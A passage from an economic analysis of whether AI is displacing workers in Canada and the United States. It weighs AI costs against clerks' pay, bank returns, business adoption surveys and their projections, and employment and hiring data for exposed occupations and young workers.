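Prices could also rise. Landymore argues that AI companies are in effect subsidising their customers, so tokens may never be this cheap again. That is hard to reconcile with how fast prices have fallen for any given level of performance, but it could be true of the newest models. If the price of a run tripled to $9, the easy task would cost $27 and still be well worth automating, but the hard task would cost $45, which is more than the clerk costs.

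### Returns at Canadian banks

Banks are a good place to look for savings from AI because they have large offices, digital records and plenty of repetitive work. Brownell (2026) reports in *Underperforming AI agents at big banks face a very human pressure* that Canada's five largest banks had moved from expensive experiments to a stricter phase by October 2026. Mitch Bouchard, who runs the software company ServiceNow's Canadian business, told Brownell that banks were assessing what their AI agents were worth and that "we're seeing banks turn things off".

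This suggests that some agents failed the break-even test in ordinary use. The evidence for how many is weak, because it comes from a supplier that helps banks make these assessments, and none of the banks gave a number. A task may also still be suitable for AI even if an agent failed the test. Reuben Piryatinsky, a consultant to the banks, said that those most successful with AI optimise every step of a process before automating it. He said that an agent following a broken process just creates more of a mess. Fixing the process first adds a set-up cost that a cheaper model would not reduce.

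TD, the parent of TD Economics, was the only one of the five to put a dollar figure on its current returns. It reported about $195 million in "AI value" for the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, which would be about $260 million over a full year. *TD cracks global top 10 for AI again* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that TD later raised its medium-term target to $500 million. A bank would be unlikely to raise its target if it were losing money on AI.

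But these amounts are weak evidence about displacement. "AI value" combines extra revenue with lower costs, and it isn't profit unless TD has already subtracted its spending on AI. The original target, from September 2025, was $200 million a year in revenue gains and $100 million in cost savings, so TD expected most of the benefit to come from selling more. Even if all $100 million came from payroll, it would cover the pay of only about 1,000 employees at $100,000 each, a modest number for one of Canada's largest banks.

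Most banks disclose even less. Twelve of 50 large banks that the research firm Evident tracks worldwide publish actual or projected returns on AI, up from eight a year earlier. Banks with good results have more reason to publish them, so the average bank is probably doing worse than these 12.

### Where AI is already cheaper

By the end of 2026, at least at large employers, AI was very likely cheaper than a person for digital tasks that come up thousands of times a year and produce results someone can check at a glance. At an insurer, these tasks would include data entry, standard letters and routine policy checks. AI can also be cheaper for small companies when they buy a finished product that needs almost no set-up.

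AI does not cost less than a worker when the person checking its output has to repeat most of the work. For example, a checker may have to read the full file on a disputed claim to judge the AI's decision. Nor does AI cost less for rare tasks that need expensive set-up, or for work where one missed error can cost more than months of savings.

AI agents fail at most complex freelance projects. In July, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched the professional on 15.8% of projects. If each project were worth $200 and a person redid every failure, an employer would spend an average of about $168 per project on redoing the work. That would leave $32 to run the AI and have someone inspect the result. Part of a failed attempt may be usable, which would lower the cost of redoing it somewhat.

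In all these cases, the obstacle is the human time that AI still needs, which shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. Whether TD's second condition is met therefore depends largely on whether the first is. If AI learns to do most office work without supervision, it will almost certainly be cheap enough, and the only remaining obstacle on TD's list will be how quickly companies adopt it.

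## How quickly companies adopt AI

In 2026 about a fifth of Canadian businesses and a quarter of American ones used AI. Both shares were rising fast, but most of the use was too light to replace workers. So whether AI meets TD's third condition, rapid adoption across companies, depends on whether light use counts as adoption.

### The official figures

In April and early May 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in 2024, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The rate was 42.3% in information and culture and 40.4% in finance and insurance, but only 9.2% in construction. Size made less difference than industry. Among businesses with at least 100 employees, 27.8% used AI, compared with 19.9% of those with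 one to four.

Canadian businesses have adopted AI faster than they planned. In the summer of 2025, Statistics Canada found that 14.5% planned to use it within 12 months, and by the next spring 19.2% already had. A year after that survey, 25.2% planned to use it within 12 months, according to HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*. If businesses have underestimated their adoption by as much as they did in the previous two years, roughly 30% will be using AI by spring 2027. Just over half still had no plans to use AI, mostly because they considered it irrelevant to what they sell.

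The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks only about their AI use in the previous two weeks. Its question used to cover only the production of goods or services, as Canada's does. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and bookkeeping, and the rate jumped to 17.3%. It was 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied.

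The Bureau then changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference, since the rate at the start of November was 25.0%.

Willison also averaged results by company size across the last six surveys before that change. The average rate was 40.7% for companies with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 34% for every smaller group. The industries that lead in Canada also lead in the United States. In May the U.S. rate was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

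The latest AI adoption rates for Canada and the United States aren't comparable, because Canada counts companies that used AI in core production at any time in a year, while the United States counts those that used it for any purpose in a two-week period. In 2025, when both countries still asked about production, the rate was 12.2% in Canada and 10% in the United States. Canada's longer window raises its figure, so this doesn't show that Canada is ahead, but it gives little support to the common view that Canada is far behind.

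### Why other surveys give much higher figures

In January, Ercolao and Caranci wrote that up to 60–80% of US companies used AI in some capacity. They said they had aggregated recent data, but their end note cites only an article about a Census Bureau survey from 2023. More recent surveys do produce figures that high. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) explains why they differ so much from the official rate. The American figures below are all from late 2025 or January 2026, and most come from Allen's note. The employment-weighted rate comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026).

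| What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers using it daily | 12% |
| Labour force at firms whose executives report AI use | 78% |

Weighting firms by employment can greatly change the measured rate of AI adoption, because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. If nine shops had two employees each, an insurer had 182, and only the insurer used AI, then just 10% of the firms would have adopted it, but that 10% would employ 91% of the workers. In the United States, about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 provide 56% of the jobs.

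Allen thinks the main reason for the gap between 18% and 78% is most likely differences in samples and units of analysis. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census Bureau's survey answers by employment, the rate rose only from 18% to 32%, so weighting alone seems to explain 14 of the 60 percentage points.

Much of the rest probably comes from differences in what people count as use. Allen suggests that businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI. In a related survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Executives can truthfully report that their company uses AI whether they draft a few emails with a chatbot or have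 an AI system that settles claims.

Canadian figures vary for similar reasons. In a survey for the Privacy Commissioner, 16% of businesses used AI, according to the Western Standard. The Business Development Bank of Canada found that 69% of small and medium-sized businesses rarely or never use AI, so up to 31% use it more often (McIntyre, 2026, *BDC launches programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses*).

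None of these surveys measures the share of workers whose employers have reorganised their jobs around AI, which would be the most useful number for judging the risk of mass displacement.

### From a chatbot to a smaller claims department

TD Economics takes its description of AI as spreading in months rather than years from *AI in Canada* (Hall, 2026), a study published in June. Hall's main argument is more cautious than that description suggests, namely that AI use in Canada may remain "broad but shallow" because it is spreading through tools that need little checking and little connection to a company's other systems.

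At an insurer, adoption usually starts when a few clerks try a chatbot. Almost nothing slows this, because chatbots cost little and the clerks may not ask permission. The Bank of Canada found that more than two-thirds of business leaders use AI themselves in a typical work week, although broad use across their companies' operations is limited. The main obstacle to broader use is privacy, since a clerk shouldn't paste a policyholder's medical records into a public chatbot. Among Canadian businesses with at least 100 employees, 30% told Statistics Canada that cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited their use of AI.

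The insurer can solve that problem by buying an approved tool and training people to use it. But only 32% of Canadian businesses that use AI had trained existing employees to use it, although the share was 68% among larger businesses.

Connecting the tool to the insurer's own records takes longer. Policies may be in one database and payments in another, with twenty years of claims in scanned files. Hall argues that Canada is at a disadvantage here because its companies are smaller, have invested less in software, and face barriers to trade within the country. This leaves them with less business over which to spread a fixed cost. Companies may also hesitate to run their operations on computers that someone else hosts, perhaps abroad. Canada has fewer than 500 data centres, compared with over 5,000 in the United States.

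Next the insurer needs a way to catch the AI's mistakes. Hall points out that this depends on the production system around the model, not the model itself. Programmers can run their code to see at once whether it fails, but an insurer may not discover a wrongly rejected claim until the policyholder complains. Where checking is costly or uncertain, companies tend to limit AI to peripheral tasks.

Managers can only then redesign the work so that the AI handles ordinary claims from start to finish and clerks see the exceptions. This change may come suddenly. If the AI can do the first and third steps of a claim but not the second, someone has to take the file over and hand it back each time. Once the AI can also do the second step, both handovers disappear, and reorganising the department may become worthwhile.

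Even a department redesigned around AI doesn't shrink immediately. An insurer, for example, may wait for clerks to retire, keep extra staff until it trusts the system, or postpone layoffs until a downturn. Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’* reports that fewer than a quarter of Canadian businesses using AI have seen their costs fall, which is unsurprising given these delays.

American data suggest that most firms using AI are still in the early steps of adoption. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to assist with tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that 71% of firms that have replaced tasks with AI have replaced only a small number. Job cuts because of AI were rare, but more common at firms that used it in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for those two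 factors, the researchers found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts. This pattern is what one would expect if chatbots alone replace few people and reorganisation replaces more, though it doesn't prove that deeper adoption causes cuts.

### How long until half of companies use AI

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. A simple way to model this is to assume that the odds of use double at regular intervals. The odds are the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't. If 12% use it, the odds are

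0.12 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.136.

Half of firms use AI when the odds reach 1, which takes

log₂(1 ÷ 0.136) ≈ 2.87 doublings.

If the odds that a firm uses AI double every two years, half of firms will use it after about 5.7 years, or after about 2.9 years if the odds double every year.

Canada's adoption rate was almost exactly 12% in spring 2025. A year later, it would have reached about 16% at the slower pace and about 21% at the faster one. It actually reached 19.2%, somewhat closer to the faster path. The same arithmetic can be used to compare other measures of AI use, and older technologies, for which Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, has collected figures.

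| Measure | Change | Odds double about every | Reaches half, at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian firms using AI in production | 6.1% to 19.2%, 2024–26 | 1.1 years | mid-2028 |
| US firms using AI in any function | 17.3% to 24.6%, Nov. 2025–Oct. 2026 | 1.4 years | end of 2028 |
| US workers using generative AI at work | 31% to 41%, Nov. 2024–Nov. 2025 | 1.6 years | autumn 2026 |
| US workers using it daily | 9% to 12%, Nov. 2024–Nov. 2025 | 2.2 years | 2032 |
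| US workers using a computer at work | 24.6% to 49.8%, 1984–97 | 8.1 years | 1997 |
| Electricity's share of US factory power | 9% to 53%, 1909–29 | 5.7 years | late 1920s |

By any of these measures, AI is spreading several times faster than computers or electricity did. But daily use, which is probably the better guide to how much work AI is changing, is growing more slowly than occasional use.

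The projected dates are rough because they are based on one or two years of data. The Business Data Lab, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's research arm, predicted in 2024 that half of Canadian businesses would use AI within three to six years, according to its *Canada’s Economy Is Fragile*. The lab's slower projection has about 19% of businesses using AI in 2026, very close to the actual figure, and half in late 2029.

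The model also assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI, but 40% of Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada that AI isn't relevant to them. If they never use it, Canada reaches 50% adoption in the second half of 2029 instead of mid-2028. Many will probably change their minds, since the share of businesses with no plans to use AI fell from 66.7% to 52.7% in one year.

### What slowed electrification

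Factory owners who adopted electricity early often replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, though this often required a new building. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity, according to research that Goldschlag cites. Hall likewise concludes from electricity and computers that lasting gains came only after companies had invested in infrastructure and skills and reorganised their work.

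An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot but leaves the claims process unchanged is like a factory with one large motor. The table therefore overstates AI's progress relative to electricity's. It uses electricity's share of factory power, but counts a company as an AI user even if it has only used AI to draft one letter.

A fairer comparison would use the share of companies that have redesigned their work. The closest figure is from the Business Data Lab, which reports that 40% of Canadian businesses using AI had developed new workflows with it. If the same share holds for the 12.2% of businesses that used AI in 2025, about 5% of all businesses have developed such workflows. To get from 5% to half, the odds must double about 4.2 times. If redesign spreads as fast as AI use has spread among Canadian companies, half will have redesigned their work by about 2030. At the pace of daily AI use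 among American workers, it would take until the mid-2030s, and at the pace of electrification, until about 2050.

The 5% probably overstates the starting point, because a "new workflow" can be as minor as a different way of answering emails. TD's downside scenario runs to the early 2030s, and given the range of dates, the third condition may or may not hold by then.

### The case for speed

AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, even at the later steps. More than a billion people already use it, so a new clerk may arrive knowing how to work with an agent. An insurer also doesn't need a new building to reorganise its claims department. Most importantly, it may not have to integrate AI itself. If the supplier of its claims software adds an agent to the next update, dozens of insurers could, in the same month, get one that already works with their records.

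Some evidence suggests that deeper uses of AI are growing quickly. Among Canadian businesses using AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% between 2025 and 2026. The number of businesses using AI also grew, so the share of all businesses with these systems rose from about 0.7% to 2.6%, nearly fourfold in a year. The figures are based on fairly few companies and don't show how important the decisions are, but they suggest that AI use is moving beyond chatbots.

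New companies could also speed up adoption by building their work around AI from the start. If a new insurer settled most claims automatically and charged 10% less, older insurers would have to follow or lose customers. Their clerks could lose work to AI even if their own employer never adopted it, and an adoption survey would record that employer as not using AI.

The evidence for this is thinner. In Canada, 25% of businesses aged three to ten years use AI, compared with 15% of those over 20 years old, and Yotzov and colleagues also found higher use at younger firms. But the rate for Canadian businesses no more than two years old is only 21.7%, lower than one would expect if most founders were building around AI. These figures don't show whether young companies are taking customers from old ones. In insurance, that would probably take years, since a new company needs a licence, capital and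 the trust of customers who rarely switch insurers.

Rapid displacement is more likely to come from large employers. TD's condition refers to adoption across companies, but in the United States, companies with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of all companies and employ more than half the workforce. Their rate of AI use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. They are also the companies with enough similar work to justify the cost of redesigning it. If they reorganised around AI within a few years, displacement could be widespread even if most businesses still had no use for AI.

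## What employment data show so far

Total employment in Canada and the United States shows no sign that AI is displacing workers in large numbers. Canada had 21.1 million employed people in November 2026, slightly more than in October, and its unemployment rate fell to 6.4%, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026). But AI could eliminate many of one group's jobs without noticeably changing a total that large. The best evidence of such a loss concerns Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of the loss AI caused.

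According to The Canadian Press, Billy-Ochieng’ and Feltmate saw the clearest signs of disruption in industries exposed to AI, such as data processing, and little evidence of it elsewhere. This fits the job totals but fits the hiring data less well, partly because an industry is the wrong unit for detecting AI's effect.

### Data processing and similar industries

In North American industry statistics, data processing belongs to a category of companies that host websites, run servers and process records for other businesses. The category leaves out most people who process data for a living. A claims clerk, for example, counts as an insurance employee, so employment in the data-processing industry might not change even if AI took over the work of every such clerk.

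The industry is part of the information sector, which was losing jobs in the United States by late 2025. Another TD Economics study, *Decoding the U.S. Labor Market* (Bushmeneva, 2025), found that computer systems design and administrative and support services were also losing jobs, while employment outside office industries kept growing. American office employment peaked in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and then stagnated.

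Bushmeneva thought AI was likely contributing, but she noted that computer systems design arguably grew too quickly after the pandemic, so some employers may just have been correcting for overhiring. The same could be true of data processing, since demand for hosting jumped when shops and offices moved online. In administrative and support services, however, employment fell below its pre-pandemic level, which overhiring can't easily explain. Weak demand might explain it, because the industry includes temporary staffing agencies and companies tend to let temporary workers go first.

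AI companies are also customers of the data processing industry, so the AI boom could add jobs at a company that runs data centres even while AI takes over some of its technicians' work. The industry's headcount is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is displacing workers.

In January, Ercolao and Caranci plotted job growth since late 2022 against AI use across many industries. American industries that used AI more had somewhat slower job growth, but there was no such pattern in Canada. Jobs with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it had virtually no growth in the United States, mainly because of weakness in information and professional services, and did much better in Canada. Jobs that AI complements grew strongly in both countries.

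Part of Canada's lead in exposed jobs may reflect its rapid population growth, which raises employment of every kind. The comparison across industries avoids most of this problem because all Canadian industries drew on the same growing population. Canada still looks better in that comparison, which may mean that it is more resilient or at an earlier stage.

Neither comparison would detect a construction company that stops hiring junior bookkeepers because AI does their work. Receptionists, payroll clerks and customer service representatives also work in almost every industry, including many that otherwise hardly use AI, so a fairer test of TD's claim has to track employment by occupation.

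### Canada's exposed jobs

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) uses Statistics Canada's monthly Labour Force Survey to track paid employees in the ten provinces from January 2015 to December 2025. It uses the same classification as TD, which counts an occupation as exposed to AI if it scores above the median, then divides the exposed occupations by complementarity. The exposed jobs with low complementarity, which AI seems most likely to replace, include data entry clerks, retail salespeople, accountants and software engineers.

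Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment in jobs highly exposed to AI rose by about 10% for men and 5% for women. Neither rate differed significantly from growth in other jobs. Vacancies fell, but at about the same rate as in low-exposure jobs. Coding jobs grew as fast as others, although workers aged 30 to 49 got most of the gains and the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

The jobs that AI seems most likely to replace also kept growing at about their old pace. Mehdi and Frenette's figures imply that men's employment in them grew by about 3.1% a year both before and after November 2022, and women's by about 1.6%. Low-exposure jobs had barely grown in the eight years before that date, but their growth then rose to a similar rate. Canada's population was growing unusually fast, so the unchanged pace in the exposed jobs may hide some weakness.

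These results are reassuring but imprecise, because a household survey has few respondents in any narrow group. Among workers with a trade certificate, for example, employment grew by about 20% in exposed jobs that AI complements and by 10% in low-exposure jobs, but not at all in the jobs AI seems most likely to replace. Even these differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance in who answered the survey. Because the survey can't confirm even a 20-point gap within such a group, it also can't rule out that AI has eliminated several percent of the group's jobs.

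Billy-Ochieng’ found a small gap in June. Over the three years to April 2026, employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity grew by about 3.5%, compared with 5.5% for all jobs. She stresses that growth was positive, but the more telling comparison is with the jobs that AI threatens less. The 5.5% includes the exposed occupations themselves. If they make up 30% of employment, which is roughly what Mehdi and Frenette's estimates imply, growth in all other jobs was

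(5.5 − 0.3 × 3.5) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 6.4%.

If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have about 2.8% more jobs, or roughly 175,000. AI probably caused only part of the shortfall, because data entry and clerical work were already declining. The shortfall is also too small to distinguish reliably from chance in Mehdi and Frenette's survey.

Age made a clearer difference than exposure to AI. Employment rose by about 5% among Canadians aged 15 to 29 and by 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Their populations grew by about 9% and 11% between 2022 and 2025, so jobs per person fell by nearly 4% for the younger group and by only about 1% for the older one. Job growth for young workers was about equally weak at every level of exposure, as far as the survey can show. If AI were the main cause, it should have been weakest in the jobs AI can replace.

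### Why hiring falls before layoffs rise

An employer's hiring over a year equals the number of people who leave plus the change it wants in headcount. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and 15 leave every year for retirement or other jobs, so it must hire 15 to stay at 100. If AI lets it manage with 90, it can shrink the department by 10% without layoffs by hiring five people that year instead of 15, a drop of two-thirds.

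Most employers would prefer this to layoffs, which cost severance pay, unsettle the people who stay and are hard to reverse if the AI works less well than expected. The insurer has to lay people off only if it wants to shrink the department by more than 15 clerks in a year. Until then, the people who lose out are the ten applicants it would otherwise have hired. They don't appear in any count of layoffs, and many of them are young, because people starting their careers depend entirely on hiring.

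Hiring can also fall without AI. Fewer clerks quit in a weak job market, and if only eight leave, an insurer that wants to keep 100 clerks hires eight. Canada has had a market like this. In the three months to November 2025, its layoff rate was 9% below the 2017–19 average and its hiring rate was 22% below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website.

The Bank of Canada therefore examined flows into and out of work instead of employment totals. It used the same Labour Force Survey as Mehdi and Frenette but a different measure of exposure, which accounts for ethical and legal limits on using AI. Judges, for example, score low although AI could do much of their work. Insurance clerks are among the most exposed workers.

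The Bank estimated how much less likely an unemployed person was to find a job if their occupation was fully exposed rather than not exposed at all. The gap widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 points in 2025. No real occupation is at either extreme, so the actual differences are smaller. For two occupations with exposure scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the estimates imply that the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2 points. But exposed workers were no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs, so the gap in unemployment risk grew only from 1.9 to 2.8 points.

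This is the pattern one would expect if AI were reducing employers' need for new staff, and it explains how Canadians in exposed occupations could struggle to find work while employment in those occupations kept growing. The evidence is weakened by its timing, because the Bank compared a five-year average from before the pandemic with a single year after it. The pandemic, a surge in immigration and a trade conflict with the United States all came in between. Immigration could matter a lot because many newcomers look for customer service and office jobs, which are highly exposed. The Bank calls its results early signals.

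A newer Statistics Canada study suggests that young people do have more trouble finding work but that AI is not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A broader cause, such as weak demand or too many applicants, would explain that better than AI would. Ercolao and Caranci came to a similar view about recent graduates, whose unemployment rate rose to a four-year high as the student population grew rapidly, then eased as that population shrank.

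The two findings are compatible. Youth hiring could have fallen in all occupations because of the economy, and somewhat further in exposed occupations because of AI. But in Canada, AI is at most a secondary cause of young people's difficulties so far.

### Young workers in the United States

The American evidence is more detailed because it comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to a large language model, then compared employment in each group, by age, with its level in November 2022.

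Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, compared with about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues conclude that AI had not caused widespread displacement, which supports TD's position.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to where it would have been at the same growth rate, employment in the exposed occupations was therefore at

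0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

or 19% too low. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups had job growth of about 10%. This is important because a general slump in, say, software or customer service should have hurt older employees too.

A loss of this size barely shows in total employment. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 employees are aged 22 to 25, slightly more than in the ADP sample, and 57 of those 100 work in the two most exposed groups, as the study found. An 11% fall leaves about 51 of those 57 jobs, while 10% growth would have produced 63. The 12 missing jobs reduce total employment growth from about 7.2% to 6%, a difference an analyst could easily attribute to interest rates or trade.

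The gap came from hiring. After 2022, young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as other young workers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California, so layoffs may be starting in some places.

The gap is also largest where AI seems to replace work. Using data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, the economists separated occupations where AI mostly completes tasks from those where it mostly assists. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10% lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automating use. This difference shrank steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations with more assisting use.

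One possible reason is that AI is better at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, than at tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. For example, a new claims clerk has mainly learned the insurer's rule book, while a colleague with 15 years' experience also knows which repair shops pad their invoices. The study found slower job growth for young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this link was no longer significant once the study accounted for how many workers in each occupation had a degree.

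Pay has not shown the same pattern as employment. Trends in base salary hardly differed by age or exposure to AI, although base salary excludes the bonuses and shares that make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs. In Canada, Ercolao and Caranci found that wages for workers aged 15 to 24 grew faster in industries that AI complements than in less exposed ones. Employers seldom cut salaries, so an early effect is more likely to appear in hiring.

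The 19% figure compares young workers' employment in occupations more exposed to AI with their employment in less exposed ones. It does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, or that employment in the exposed occupations fell by 19%. If a graduate who can't find work as an analyst takes a job in a restaurant, she lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one, so the comparison counts her twice. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. In the extreme case where young people diverted by AI accounted for all the growth in less exposed jobs, the right comparison would be with zero growth, and the loss would be 11%.

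In its January study, TD misreported an earlier version of this research when it wrote that AI "caused a 13% drop in entry-level jobs". The 13% was a decline relative to less exposed workers, and the Stanford economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. That figure was also calculated differently from the current measure, on which the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

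### The dispute over the cause

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs could have led companies to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The estimated gap barely changed when they adjusted for this sensitivity. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which interest rates are less able to explain.

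Another objection is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The gap stayed about the same when the economists excluded computer occupations, and shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms. In a longer sample starting in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by late 2022, reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came afterwards, so overhiring can't be the whole explanation.

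The early timing also counts against the AI explanation. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT came out on November 30 that year, and in September 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. AI can hardly have caused much of the decline before then, though it could have become a more important cause later.

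The economists also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other possible explanations. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed fifth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower | 11 to 25 lower |
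| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower | 10 to 26 lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower | 6 to 24 lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower | 19 lower to 1 higher |
| All three | 8 points lower | 19 lower to 3 higher |

Remote work is another plausible explanation for the decline in junior hiring, because new employees are harder to train from a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it explained little, but Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online profiles and job postings. When Brynjolfsson's team applied a similar method to the ADP payroll records, exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the data, and nobody has shown which data set is more representative.

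Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. If so, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish these possibilities. But the study found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, so education is unlikely to explain all of it.

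The results may also not apply to the whole country. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample overrepresents exposed jobs. The American Community Survey, a government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The smaller gap is not statistically significant. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly on education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain some of the difference.

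Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is responsible for the gap. Interest rates and overhiring seem to be poor explanations because the gap was still widening in 2026, and the pattern by age and type of AI use is what one would expect from automation. AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of young Americans in some office occupations, but 19% is very likely too high an estimate of its effect on exposed young workers nationwide.

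### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Counts of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI can also mislead, because each company chooses which reason to give. An insurer that cuts 200 jobs because it lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may replace 200 clerks with AI and call it a restructuring to avoid bad publicity. A third may cut jobs to pay for its AI spending, although AI has not taken over anyone's work.

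Even honest layoff announcements would miss most of AI's effect on jobs if that effect comes through reduced hiring. An insurer that shrinks from 100 clerks to 90 by not replacing people who leave has no AI layoffs to announce. Neither does one that lays off clerks because it lost customers to a more automated competitor. Layoff counts can also overstate the net loss of jobs, since they don't subtract the people a company hires elsewhere because of AI.

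Surveys of all businesses are somewhat better because they include companies that made no announcement. About 6% of Canadian businesses using AI told Statistics Canada that they had reduced employment because of it, Mehdi and Frenette report. That share was the same in 2023–24 and 2024–25, but the number of businesses using AI doubled, so the share of all businesses reporting cuts rose from about 0.4% to 0.7%. Nobody knows how many jobs these businesses cut. Almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon*. But a manager may answer "no change" after leaving one vacancy unfilled, and may not know whether the firm would have hired more without AI.

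### What the data can rule out

TD's economists are right that AI had not displaced workers on a large scale by mid-2026. Employment in the fifth of American occupations most exposed to AI had grown by 4%, and exposed workers were not losing their jobs more often.

The data do not rule out a loss of several percent of the jobs in exposed Canadian occupations, because the survey is too imprecise and clerical work was already shrinking. AI's effect on young Americans could also be close to zero, since the estimate that adjusts for all three rival explanations is consistent with no gap. A larger government data set with monthly figures by age and occupation would make both estimates more precise.

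The data are also a poor guide to the next few years. The payroll records end in June 2026, before companies could have reorganised around the much more capable agents released that autumn. The lack of layoffs is limited reassurance, because occupations can also shrink when employers stop replacing people who leave. If 15% of workers leave every year, this would cut an occupation by almost half in four years. Layoffs among exposed workers would rise only if employers wanted to cut jobs even faster than that, or if too few people were leaving on their own.

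## How AI job losses would raise the unemployment rate

In TD's downside scenario, the extra 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points of unemployment would mean about 160,000 to 320,000 more unemployed people in Canada, or 1.2 to 2.4 million in the United States. That is milder than a serious recession. But many more people could lose their jobs over the whole period, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are out of work and looking for a job at a given moment.

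### The figure in people

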